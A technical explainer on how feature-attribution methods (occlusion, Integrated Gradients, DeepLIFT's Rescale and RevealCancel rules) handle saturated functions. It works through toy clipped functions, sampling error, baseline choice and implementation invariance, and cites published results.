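A method can fail a saturation test without using gradients. Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, is the same calculation as the ablation key, so it gives scores of 0 and 0 at (1, 1), and 0.5 and 0 at (2, 0.5). If we read these scores as contributions, they leave out all of the rise at (1, 1) and half of it at (2, 0.5).

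Ancona and colleagues show why occlusion has the same weakness as the gradient. A feature's occlusion score equals its value times the average slope of the output as the feature moves from 0 to that value while the other features stay fixed. At (1, 1), moving x₁ from 0 to 1 takes the total from 1 to 2. The slope is 0 over that whole range, so the occlusion score is also 0.

At (2, 0.5), moving x₁ from 0 to 2 raises the total from 0.5 to 2.5. The slope is 1 for the first quarter of that distance and 0 for the rest, so the average slope is 0.25 and x₁ scores 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Moving x₂ from 0 to 0.5 keeps the total at 2 or above, where the slope is always 0, so x₂ scores 0. Averaging slopes over a distance therefore helps only if part of that distance is off the plateau.

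Sundararajan and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near the input. These methods are not guaranteed to explore beyond the flat part of the function.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) lists occlusion, PredDiff, CXPlain, permutation tests and leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) as methods that remove single features. It also describes the reverse approach, which adds each feature on its own to an empty set. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), that approach would give each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2 instead of 0.

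The problem also occurs in finance. *Portfolio Performance Attribution via Shapley Value* (2021) gives a two-feature example in which leaving out one feature at a time assigns no performance to either feature.

Features in real data are rarely perfect substitutes, so they may lose only part of their credit. *TempShap* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting, tests two equally noisy copies of one signal. Removing one copy at a time credits the pair with about half of what the model loses when both are removed. The pair probably gets some credit because each copy has its own noise, so the second copy adds information to the first.

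In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) argue that when either of two features is enough on its own, it may be better to give them equal importance than to give both zero. They test this on a trained image network by adjusting two patches of an image until either patch alone gives the same output as both together, so that removing one changes almost nothing. They then measure the correlation between the two patches' scores, which shows whether a method scores the patches alike but not whether it gives them enough credit in total.

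Removing features in groups can recover some of the missing credit. For the clipped sum at (1, 1), removing both features lowers the output from 1 to 0, but this doesn't show how to divide the credit between them. When Ancona and colleagues covered parts of a photograph with grey squares, the scores were concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

They also tested a network with sigmoid units by removing pixels from a handwritten digit, starting with the highest-scoring ones. Removing pixels in the order ranked by occlusion had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 pixels, the Integrated Gradients order did. They suggest that when many white pixels are present, each one matters little on its own, even though deleting several together lowers the output.

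## When does Integrated Gradients pass?

Integrated Gradients passes a saturation test when the straight line from baseline to input crosses the region where the output changes and the program samples enough slopes there. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score of feature i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature moves.

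### Scores on the five cases

For the clipped line with an input of 2 and a baseline of 0, the calculation has three steps:

1. The point at fraction α of the line is x = 2α.
2. The slope is 1 until x reaches 1, at α = 0.5, and 0 after that, so the average slope is 0.5.
3. The distance is 2, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which matches the answer key.

Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) report a score of 2 for this example in *Integrated Decision Gradients*. That score violates completeness, because the output rises by only 1. It equals the distance times the slope on the first half of the line, with no averaging over the flat half.

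On the clipped sum at (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2α and reach 1 halfway along the line, where both slopes drop from 1 to 0. Each feature therefore has an average slope of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. At (2, 0.5), the inputs add up to 2.5α and reach 1 after 40% of the line. Both average slopes are therefore 0.4, and multiplying them by the distances of 2 and 0.5 gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

| Case | Part of the line with a slope | Average slopes | Scores |
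|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped line at 2 | first 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| Clipped sum at (1, 1) | first 50% | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Clipped sum at (2, 0.5) | first 40% | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Clipped difference at (4, 1) | first third | 1/3 and −1/3 | 4/3 and −1/3 |
| Sigmoid at (5, 5) | all of it, but steepest at the start | 0.05 each | 0.24998 each |

The sigmoid's average slope is its rise divided by the change in its input, or 0.49995/10. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule uses the same ratio for a single unit.

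### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, by which integrating a function's slope over an interval gives the change in its value. The proof has four steps:

1. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at fraction α of the line. Then g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x).
2. By the chain rule, the slope of g at α is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ at that point.
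3. Integrating this sum from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores, because each distance is a constant.
4. By the fundamental theorem, the same integral equals g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′).

A corner doesn't affect the proof if the line crosses it at a single point, because one point adds nothing to an integral. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) requires the partial derivatives to exist almost everywhere along the path. A line that runs along a corner breaks that condition. For example, a network can compute min(x₁, x₂) as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ReLU's input is always 0. A program that takes the ReLU's slope to be 0 when its input is 0 gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, although min is symmetric in the two features.

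Sensitivity(a) assumes that only one feature differs from its baseline. Every other feature stays at its baseline along the path and scores 0, so by completeness the feature that differs receives the whole change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that completeness implies Sensitivity(a), but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the argument also needs the other features to stay at their baselines. They show that the argument holds for any path on which no feature reverses direction, but can fail on other paths.

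The clipped sum is a counterexample. Let the baseline be (0, 0) and the input (2, 0), so only x₁ differs. Take a path that raises x₂ to 1, then raises x₁ to 2, then lowers x₂ back to 0. The output rises to 1 during the first move and stays there. Integrating the slopes along this path gives x₂ a score of 1 and x₁ a score of 0. These scores are complete, but they give all the credit to x₂, which has the same value in the baseline and the input.

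Completeness and Sensitivity(a) don't require the straight line either. At (1, 1), a path that raises x₁ before x₂ gives scores of 1 and 0, which satisfy both axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), which proposes a different path, notes that changing the path preserves the axioms of Integrated Gradients, except possibly symmetry.

### Too few points on the slope

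A program can't compute the slope at every point on the path, so Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into equal intervals and average the slopes at the ends of the intervals. For the clipped line at x = 100, the function rises only over the first 1% of the path. With 50 intervals, the points fall at x = 2, 4 and so on up to 100, all on the plateau, so the program returns 0 instead of the true score of 1. The next table uses 0 as the slope at the corner, x = 1.

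| Number of points | Distance between points | Points before the corner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0.990 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 199 | 0.503 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.333 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.95 |

Adding points can make the score worse, as in the fall from 0.99 to 0.50. The error here never exceeds the distance between points, so at least 2,000 points are needed to guarantee an error of at most 0.05. The usual range of 20 to 300 is therefore only a rule of thumb. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear.

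The position of the points matters as well as their number. If the program takes the slope at the start of each interval, 50 points give a score of 2, because the slope at x = 0 is applied to the whole interval from 0 to 2. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule that places points more densely near both ends of a line, gives 1.01 with 50 points because three of them fall before the corner. The denser placement helps only when the rise is near an end. If a function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 50.5 and x = 51.5, the nearest points are at about 48.4 and 51.6, both outside the rise, so the score is 0 again.

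Smooth functions are easier because their slopes can't jump. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) bounds the error of the end-of-interval rule by L × d²/(2m), where L limits how quickly the gradient changes along the line, d is the line's length and m is the number of points. In the sigmoid case with 50 points, the bound on the error in the total is 0.096. The actual error is 0.025, which is 5% of the change in output. The bound doesn't apply to the clipped line, because no finite L covers a slope that drops from 1 to 0 at a corner.

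### Checking the sum

At x = 100 with 50 points, the scores add up to 0 while the output has risen by 1, so comparing the two reveals the error. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this comparison and increasing the number of steps if the two differ. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for smooth functions, the gap is exactly the numerical error in the sum of the scores.

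Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. Suppose a model computes one clipped line on x₁ and subtracts another on x₂, with both inputs at 100 and both baselines at 0. The true scores are 1 and −1. With 50 points, the program returns 0 for both, and their sum matches the change in output, which is also 0. Repeating the calculation with many more points and comparing each score would reveal the error.

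*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integration to routes through a network and makes both checks on 1,012 validation images of the class "3". It compares each route's contribution with its value at 512 steps, and compares the sum of the contributions with the change in output. The sum differs from that change by less than 1% even with 8 steps, and the paper describes the error as negligible at 64.

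However, its error figures exclude the images whose contributions were all exactly zero, 179 at 8 steps and 38 at 16. The paper doesn't give a cause. One possibility is that too few points landed on the sloped part of the path, which would also explain why fewer images had all-zero contributions at 16 steps. The omitted images would then have the worst errors, since a score of zero misses the entire change in output.

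Recent papers use very different numbers of points. Walker and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients with 50 steps in Captum, a library of attribution methods, and called 50 a common choice for path methods. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of language models, used 512 points for 123 of its baselines and 2,048 for the other five. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the gap between the scores and the change in output for individual samples, so readers can see whether some samples have large gaps even when the average is good.

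Another solution is to put the points where they are most useful. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) uses about 1% of the validation images to estimate where slopes change fastest, then applies the resulting points to the whole dataset. Walker and colleagues adapt the points to each image by computing the output at evenly spaced points, then taking more gradients where it changed most.

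On the clipped line at 100, the adaptive approach finds the rise with 50 intervals, because the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. It would then put all 50 gradients between those two points. Taking the slope at the end of each smaller interval gives a score of 0.96. Comparing outputs always detects a lasting rise, which sampling slopes can miss, but it can still miss a rise that reverses before the next point.

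### A baseline on the plateau

On the clipped line, the output is 1 at both the input of 2 and a baseline of 1.5, so the correct score is 0. Every complete method returns 0 here, regardless of how many points it uses, and a test with an expected score of 1 is wrong. To explain why the output is 1 instead of 0, a user needs a baseline where the output is 0. With several features, a straight path from baseline to input that stays on a plateau gives every feature a score of 0, even if some of them would change the output along another path.

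Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the network's output at the baseline is close to zero. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, because a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope could also bring a network's score for "elephant" to zero. Attributions computed from that baseline could reflect features of the altered picture.

Averaging over several baselines reduces the dependence on any one of them, but baselines on the plateau still lower the score. For the clipped line at an input of 2, a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1 and a baseline of 1.5 gives 0, so their average is 0.5. The averaged score measures how far the output is above its average over the baselines, rather than above its value at a single baseline.

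A feature can also get a zero score because it equals its baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a network classifying an image of a blackbird, with a black image as the baseline. The black pixels may help the network recognise the bird, but they match the baseline, so their scores are zero whatever their slopes. The remedies they list include averaging the results for a black and a white baseline, and using training images as baselines.

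### When the plateau isn't flat for every feature

The plateaus in the clipped functions contribute nothing, because every slope there is zero. But in a trained network, the output can be nearly constant along the line while many individual slopes are far from zero. The effects of these slopes on the output cancel, but each slope still adds to its own feature's score.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) includes an example image for which the output hardly changes from α = 0.3 to α = 1, but the gradient stays large. Kapishnikov et al. found that gradients at different points tend to be correlated, so they cancel less than random gradients would, and pixels that don't affect the prediction can get scores well away from zero.

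Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much the plateau adds, using 2,500 ImageNet validation images and three image classifiers. For each image, they computed Integrated Gradients with 200 steps and a baseline of zeros. They split the line from the baseline to the image at the point where the output first passed 90% of its total change. Left IG is the score from the part before the split, Right IG is the score from the part after it, and the two add up to the full score.

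| Network | Average position of the split | Size of Right IG relative to Left IG | Similarity of Left IG to full IG | Similarity of Right IG to full IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The sizes are L2 norms (the square root of the sum of squared scores), and the similarities are cosine similarities, which equal 1 when two maps are proportional. By completeness, the Right IG scores sum to only 10% of the change in output, but they are larger overall than the Left IG scores, and the full map resembles them more closely. When Miglani and colleagues moved the split to 99% of the change, Right IG was still larger on average for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50.

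They then tested which map ranked the pixels best. They replaced pixels with zeros in steps of 10%, once starting with the highest-scoring pixels and once with the lowest, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. On Inception-v3, the area was 0.284 for Left IG, 0.249 for full IG and 0.157 for Right IG, and the order was the same on the other networks. Left IG also varied least when they made small random changes to the image.

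The experiment used Integrated Gradients to explain the logit, the class score before conversion to a probability. Explaining the probability instead can reduce the noise for confident predictions. If we ignore the other classes, the probability's slope is the logit's slope multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the probability. At p = 0.99 this factor is about 0.01, so slopes on the plateau contribute little to the attributions. Miglani and colleagues warn that this doesn't solve the problem generally, and advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the line before relying on the attributions.

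### Noise or cancelling contributions?

These results show that slopes on the plateau can dominate an attribution map, but a constant output doesn't prove that those slopes are noise. For example, the linear model x₁ − x₂ outputs 0 along the whole line from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), because x₁ raises the output exactly as much as x₂ lowers it. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ an attribution of 1 and x₂ an attribution of −1, the same as multiplying each coefficient by its input. A method that ignores slopes wherever the output is constant would give both features 0.

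Walker and colleagues make that rule an axiom. Their method, Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), multiplies each slope by the rate at which the output is changing along the line, so points on a plateau add nothing. IDG therefore gives both features of x₁ − x₂ a score of 0 at (1, 1), which is wrong for a linear model if the scores should measure contribution.

Even so, it did well in tests that rank pixels. Walker and colleagues used 5,000 ImageNet images, three classifiers and four measures. In the insertion test, they restored pixels to a blurred image, starting with the highest scores, so a higher result is better. In the deletion test, they removed pixels in the same order, so a lower result is better. On ResNet101, the results were:

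| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.498 | 0.181 |
| Left IG | 0.535 | 0.148 |
| Guided IG | 0.547 | 0.155 |
| Adversarial gradient integration | 0.561 | 0.172 |
| IDG | 0.592 | 0.108 |

IDG had the best result in all twelve combinations of classifier and measure. Part of its lead came from the adaptive choice of points, which required extra evaluations of the model. In a separate comparison on ResNet101 with evenly spaced points for both methods, the insertion score was 0.546 for IDG and 0.513 for Integrated Gradients. Adaptive points raised these scores to 0.586 and 0.532.

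These tests use only the order of the scores, so they can't detect errors in size, but the clipped line can. At x = 2, the output changes at a rate of 2 over the first half of the path. IDG gives 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2, twice the actual change in output. At x = 100 it gives 100, even though the output is still 1. Walker and colleagues claim that IDG satisfies completeness when the function never decreases along the path. The clipped line never decreases, so it is a counterexample.

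### Other weights and other paths

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights in the opposite direction. The method averages Integrated Gradients over baselines spread along the line. Kamalov and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread baselines, this is the same as multiplying the slope at fraction α by α. Slopes near the original baseline then count for little, which is a disadvantage when the output rises early and then saturates. On the clipped line at 2, the score is 0.25. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output along the line, so the method doesn't satisfy standard completeness, as Kamalov and colleagues acknowledge.

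They also prove that evenly spread baselines cut the variance from random gradient noise to a third, and they confirm this on three small functions. But the method also shrinks the scores. For a linear model it halves them, while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58% of its former value, so the noise is larger relative to the score than before.

Guided IG keeps the weights and changes the path. At each step it finds the features with the smallest absolute slopes, typically the lowest 10%, and moves only those towards their input values, so features with large slopes move later. The scores remain complete, and no feature reverses direction, so Sensitivity(a) holds too. In each of the five test cases, the features' slopes have the same absolute size, and Guided IG as Kapishnikov and colleagues define it moves tied features together. It therefore gives the same scores as Integrated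 Gradients, so these cases can't show whether its path is better.

| Method | Clipped line at 2 | Clipped line at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 |
| Left IG, split at 90% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| IDG | 2 | 100 |
| Path-sampled IG, even spread | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Guided IG | 1 | 1 |

All these scores are non-zero, so every method in the table satisfies Sensitivity(a) on the clipped line. Only Integrated Gradients and Guided IG would pass a completeness test with a tolerance of 0.05. Left IG fails this test because it discards the last 10% of the rise in output, and dividing its scores by 0.9 would correct the total.

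Later papers propose other paths. *EAP-GP* (2025) looks for the circuit, the set of internal connections that produces a behaviour in a network. It reports that straight-line integration gets stuck in saturated regions, and adapts the path to the model to avoid them. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) traces noise in image attribution maps to fine detail that enters too early, so its path introduces broad structure first.

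Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, object that Integrated Gradients depends on a single line of inputs. In a two-feature test, they moved a small bump in the function around a circle and recorded the scores at a fixed point far from the bump. The Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially when the bump crossed the line from the baseline to that point. Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces each point on the line with an average over a spread of inputs that narrows towards the actual input, and the bump affected its scores less.

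Murphy and Shrestha also compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet images with two classifiers. Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure. One measure ranks pixels by positive scores only, then subtracts the deletion result from the insertion result. On this measure, with ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 0.076 and the plain gradient scored 0.004.

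## How does DeepLIFT get credit through a flat unit?

DeepLIFT replaces a unit's slope with the change in the unit's output from the baseline divided by the change in its input. On the clipped sum at (1, 1), the ReLU's slope is 0, but its input has fallen from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio is −1/−2 = 0.5, so the features still receive credit.

### Multipliers and the Rescale rule

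Shrikumar and colleagues call such a ratio a multiplier. The multiplier from x to a later unit t is C/Δx, where Δx is the change in x since the baseline and C is how much that change contributes to the change in t. A partial derivative is the same quotient for an infinitely small change, which is why Sixt and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as backpropagation extended to finite differences. Three rules give the multipliers:

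- **Linear rule:** in a weighted sum, an input's multiplier is its weight.
- **Rescale rule:** for an activation function, the multiplier is the change in output divided by the change in input.
- **Chain rule:** the multiplier along a route through the network is the product of the multipliers on that route, and a feature's total multiplier is the sum over all its routes.

A feature's score is its total multiplier times its distance from the baseline. The program runs the network forward on the baseline and on the input, and records how much each unit has changed. For the clipped sum at (1, 1), the changes are:

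| Step | At the baseline | At (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| z = 1 − x₁ − x₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(z) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One backward pass then combines the multipliers:

1. The multiplier from h to y is the weight, −1.
2. The multiplier from z to h is 0.5, so the signal at z is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. The multiplier from each feature to z is −1, so each feature gets −0.5 × −1 = 0.5.

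Both features have moved by 1, so both score 0.5. At (2, 0.5), z falls by 2.5 and h falls by 1. The ReLU's ratio is therefore 0.4, and the features score 0.8 and 0.2.

Shrikumar and colleagues write that the multiplier from h to y in this example is −1 even though the derivative there is 0. That derivative is also −1, and the derivative that is 0 is the one from z to h.

The multiplier shrinks as the input moves further along the plateau, but the input's distance from the reference grows in proportion, so the score stays the same. On the clipped line at x = 100, the multiplier is 0.01 and the score is 0.01 × 100 = 1. The Rescale rule can't miss the rise the way Integrated Gradients did there with 50 points, because it doesn't sample points.

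The scores also don't jump at the edge of the plateau. Each feature of the clipped sum gets 0.495 at (0.495, 0.495) and 0.5 at (0.505, 0.505), while gradient times input drops to 0 at the second point. For ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, the Rescale rule gives x a score of 0.01, the actual change in output, and gives the constant nothing because it never changes.

In the 2016 preprint's two-input network, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 although both gradients are 0. Shrikumar and colleagues attribute a third of the fall to x₁ and two-thirds to x₂.

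A multiplier can still be 0 if the unit's output is the same at the baseline and the input. On the clipped line, this happens with a baseline of 1.5 and an input of 2, and 0 is the correct score. If the unit's input barely differs from its baseline value, the ratio is numerically unstable because its denominator is tiny. In that case, Shrikumar and colleagues use the ordinary derivative, which the ratio approaches as the difference shrinks.

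Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is the gradient times the input's difference from the baseline, with each activation function's slope replaced by its change in output divided by its change in input. A programmer can therefore implement it by overriding the gradient of each activation function in standard software. LRP uses the same ratio without subtracting the baseline values, so the two methods agree for a baseline of zero if the network has no constants and every activation function outputs 0 at 0. The network for the clipped sum has constants, so LRP gives 0 where DeepLIFT gives 0.5.

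### Why one unit can't separate Rescale from Integrated Gradients

On the clipped sum, Rescale gives the two inputs scores of 0.5 and 0.5 at (1, 1), and 0.8 and 0.2 at (2, 0.5). Integrated Gradients gives the same scores. The two methods agree exactly on any model of the form g(w·x + b), a weighted sum followed by one activation function g.

1. On the straight line from baseline to input, the sum moves from z′ to z at a constant rate.
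2. At each point, the slope for feature i is its weight wᵢ times the slope of g.
3. The weight is constant, so the average slope for feature i is wᵢ times the average slope of g.
4. The average slope of g between z′ and z is its total change divided by the change in its input, (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′).
5. Multiplying by the feature's distance gives

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × wᵢ × (g(z) − g(z′)) / (z − z′)

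The last factor is the Rescale multiplier for g, so this is also the DeepLIFT score. If z equals z′, the sum is constant along the line. Integrated Gradients then uses the slope of g at z, and the Rescale rule does the same when it falls back on the derivative.

All five test cases have this form, apart from a final step such as 1 − h that only flips the sign and adds a constant. The two methods therefore give the same scores on all five, so a tester who uses only these cases can't tell which method a program implements.

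The Rescale rule and Integrated Gradients also agree when a network has one layer of such units and its output is a weighted sum of theirs, because both methods score each unit separately and add the results with the same weights. For example, on x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the network for min(x₁, x₂), both give scores of 1 and 0 at (1, 3).

The 2016 preprint contains a related rule for maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The rule divides the straight line from the reference input to the actual input into stretches on which one sum is the largest. It then averages the weights of those sums in proportion to the length of each stretch. For a single maxout unit, this is an exact calculation of Integrated Gradients.

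### A test that separates them

To separate the methods, a test needs activation functions in sequence. The clipped sum can provide one, because clipping x₁ at 1 before adding x₂ makes no difference when both inputs are non-negative:

- **Single-clip network:** min(1, x₁ + x₂)
- **Double-clip network:** min(1, min(1, x₁) + x₂)

At (2, 1), measured from (0, 0), both networks' outputs rise from 0 to 1. In the single-clip network, the sum rises by 3 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/3 and the Rescale scores are 2/3 and 1/3. The double-clip network needs more steps:

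1. At the inner clip, x₁ rises by 2 and the output by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2.
2. The input to the outer clip rises by 2, of which 1 comes from the inner clip and 1 from x₂. Its output rises by 1, so the multiplier is 1/2.
3. The score for x₁ is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.
4. The score for x₂ is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

| Network | Rescale: x₁ and x₂ | Integrated Gradients: x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Single-clip | 2/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 and 1/3 |
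| Double-clip | 1/2 and 1/2 | 2/3 and 1/3 |

The networks have the same slopes at every point on the line to (2, 1), except at isolated corners, so Integrated Gradients gives them the same scores. The output rises over the first third of the line, where both clips have a slope of 1. The inner clip keeps rising until halfway, but this doesn't affect the output because the outer clip is already flat. The Rescale rule multiplies one ratio for each clip, regardless of where on the line each clip rises. Ancona and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as an approximation to Integrated Gradients for this reason. DeepLIFT replaces each activation function's slope with an average, and the chain rule doesn't generally hold for averages.

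Every pair of scores in the table adds up to 1, so they all pass a completeness test. The unit test has to run the method on both networks and check that the scores match. The Rescale scores differ by 1/6, well above a tolerance of 0.05. Shapley values also give 1/2 each at this point, so the equal division is defensible in itself. The Rescale rule is at fault because it gives different scores for the same function depending on how the network computes it.

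### The implementation-invariance objection

Sundararajan and colleagues made this objection to DeepLIFT in 2017. But implementation invariance applies only to networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs, and the single-clip and double-clip networks differ on some inputs. At (2, −0.5), for example, the single-clip output is 1 and the double-clip output is 0.5. A defender of DeepLIFT could therefore reply that the networks are different functions, even though their outputs match on all non-negative inputs.

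Sundararajan and colleagues' own example avoids this reply. Their networks are equal everywhere:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two networks differ only in whether they subtract the 1 before or after the first ReLU. The order could matter only when x₁ is below 1, and then both outputs are 0. Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

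In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. The Rescale scores are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 for x₁ and −1 × 1/2 = −0.5 for x₂. In g, the outer ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU turns a rise of 3 in x₁ into a rise of 2, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

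Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the problem to the chain rule failing for ratios of changes, which they call discrete gradients. But the two sides of the inequality they give as evidence are equal whenever the denominators are non-zero, because the change in the middle quantity cancels when the ratios for the two steps are multiplied. For a single feature passing through any sequence of clips, the ratios always multiply to the total change in output divided by the change in input. The discrepancy appears when several features feed into one unit, because the unit's ratio depends on their combined change but applies equally to each feature.

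They set this requirement because a network may have more parameters than it needs to represent a function, so training can reach different parameters for the same function, depending on the starting values. If two hospitals trained networks that gave identical diagnoses for every scan, DeepLIFT could still highlight different parts of the same scan for each network. A doctor who compared the two maps might conclude that the networks relied on different evidence.

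The objection matters less to someone who wants to know how a particular network reaches its output, because that question includes the network's internal steps. But a feature attribution is a claim about inputs and an output, so a user would reasonably expect two networks that compute the same function to get the same attribution. The 1/6 difference here is weak evidence of how large the discrepancy is in trained networks. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT usually approximated Integrated Gradients well, especially for simple models.

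How the model is coded can matter too. The Captum library has separate code to apply the Rescale rule to functions that a model calls directly, such as an exponential, because the hooks it attaches to the model's components can't detect those calls. An implementation that uses only hooks would probably use the ordinary derivative for these calls, which brings back the saturation problem wherever the function is flat.

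### Units that multiply

The Rescale rule covers activation functions with one input, so it doesn't specify how to pass credit through a product of two units. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) × ReLU(x₂) to show that their version of DeepLIFT loses completeness on such products. They don't give a numerical example, but the input (3, 2) with a baseline of (0, 0) illustrates the problem. Both ReLUs rise from 0 to 2, and the output rises from 0 to 4.

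Their version uses the ordinary derivative at the multiplication. The derivative for each factor is the value of the other factor, which is 2. Each ReLU has changed by 2, so each feature gets 2 × 2 = 4. The total is 8, twice the actual rise, because the method credits each factor with the whole product.

The 2016 preprint already gave a rule that avoids this. It multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other factor's values at the baseline and the input. Here that average is 1, so each feature gets 2 and the total is 4. Integrated Gradients also gives a total of 4 but splits it into 8/3 for x₁ and 4/3 for x₂. The product stays at 0 until x₁ reaches 1, and after that x₂ is on average the larger factor, so the slope for x₁ is larger.

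Products matter for saturation because a gate in a recurrent network is a sigmoid that multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes. Consider σ(x₁) × x₂ at (10, 1), with a baseline of (0, 1). Only x₁ differs from its baseline, and the change opens the gate from 0.5 to almost 1, raising the output by 0.49995. Sensitivity(a) therefore requires a non-zero score for x₁. The gradient with respect to x₁ is only 0.000045 at (10, 1), so gradient times input gives x₁ a score of about 0.0005.

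The documentation for kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, the code from Shrikumar and colleagues' laboratory, describes an implementation by Poerner and colleagues that handles products by treating the gate as a fixed weight and giving all the credit to the signal. In this example, the signal's change is 0 and the gate gets no credit, so both scores are 0 and the method violates Sensitivity(a). The averaging rule from the 2016 preprint correctly gives x₁ 0.49995. The ordinary derivative gives the same score because only one factor has changed. Testing for the derivative's double counting requires a baseline from which both factors change.

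For networks with products, the same documentation recommends DeepSHAP, an implementation in the SHAP library, because its rule preserves the total. It warns that DeepExplain, Ancona and colleagues' software, will probably not preserve the total.

### RevealCancel

The Rescale rule applies the same ratio to all of a unit's inputs, even if some push it up and others push it down. In the network for min(x₁, x₂), the ReLU computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), its input is −2, so its output is 0, the same as at the baseline. The ratio is therefore 0 and x₂ gets no credit, although setting x₂ to 0 would lower the network's output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum.

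Their alternative, RevealCancel, separates the change in a unit's input into a positive part Δz⁺ and a negative part Δz⁻. For a unit with activation function f and a baseline input of z′, the positive part's effect on the output is

Δy⁺ = ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁺) − f(z′)] + ½ [f(z′ + Δz⁺ + Δz⁻) − f(z′ + Δz⁻)]

The first bracket is the effect of adding the positive part before the negative part, and the second is the effect of adding it after. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps the two parts. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of the two parts. Each part has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δz⁺ or Δy⁻/Δz⁻. For the minimum function at (1, 3), RevealCancel gives each feature 0.5.

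The clipped difference, min(1, x₁ − x₂), shows the effect on a plateau. The network computes z = 1 − x₁ + x₂, so at (4, 1), x₁ lowers z by 4 and x₂ raises it by 1, relative to a baseline of (0, 0). The table tracks h = ReLU(z), which is 1 at the baseline.

| Part of the change in z | Effect on h if added first | Effect on h if added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, from x₁ | 1 to 0, or −1 | 2 to 0, or −2 | −1.5 |
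| +1, from x₂ | 1 to 2, or +1 | 0 to 0, or 0 | +0.5 |

The output is 1 − h, so the signs reverse, and the scores are 3/2 for x₁ and −1/2 for x₂. The Rescale rule instead divides the fall of 1 in h by the fall of 3 in z. The resulting multiplier of 1/3 gives scores of 4/3 and −1/3, the same as Integrated Gradients. Both pairs add up to 1 and have the right signs, so both pass a test of completeness and sign. Anyone writing a test with exact expected scores would have to choose between the rules.

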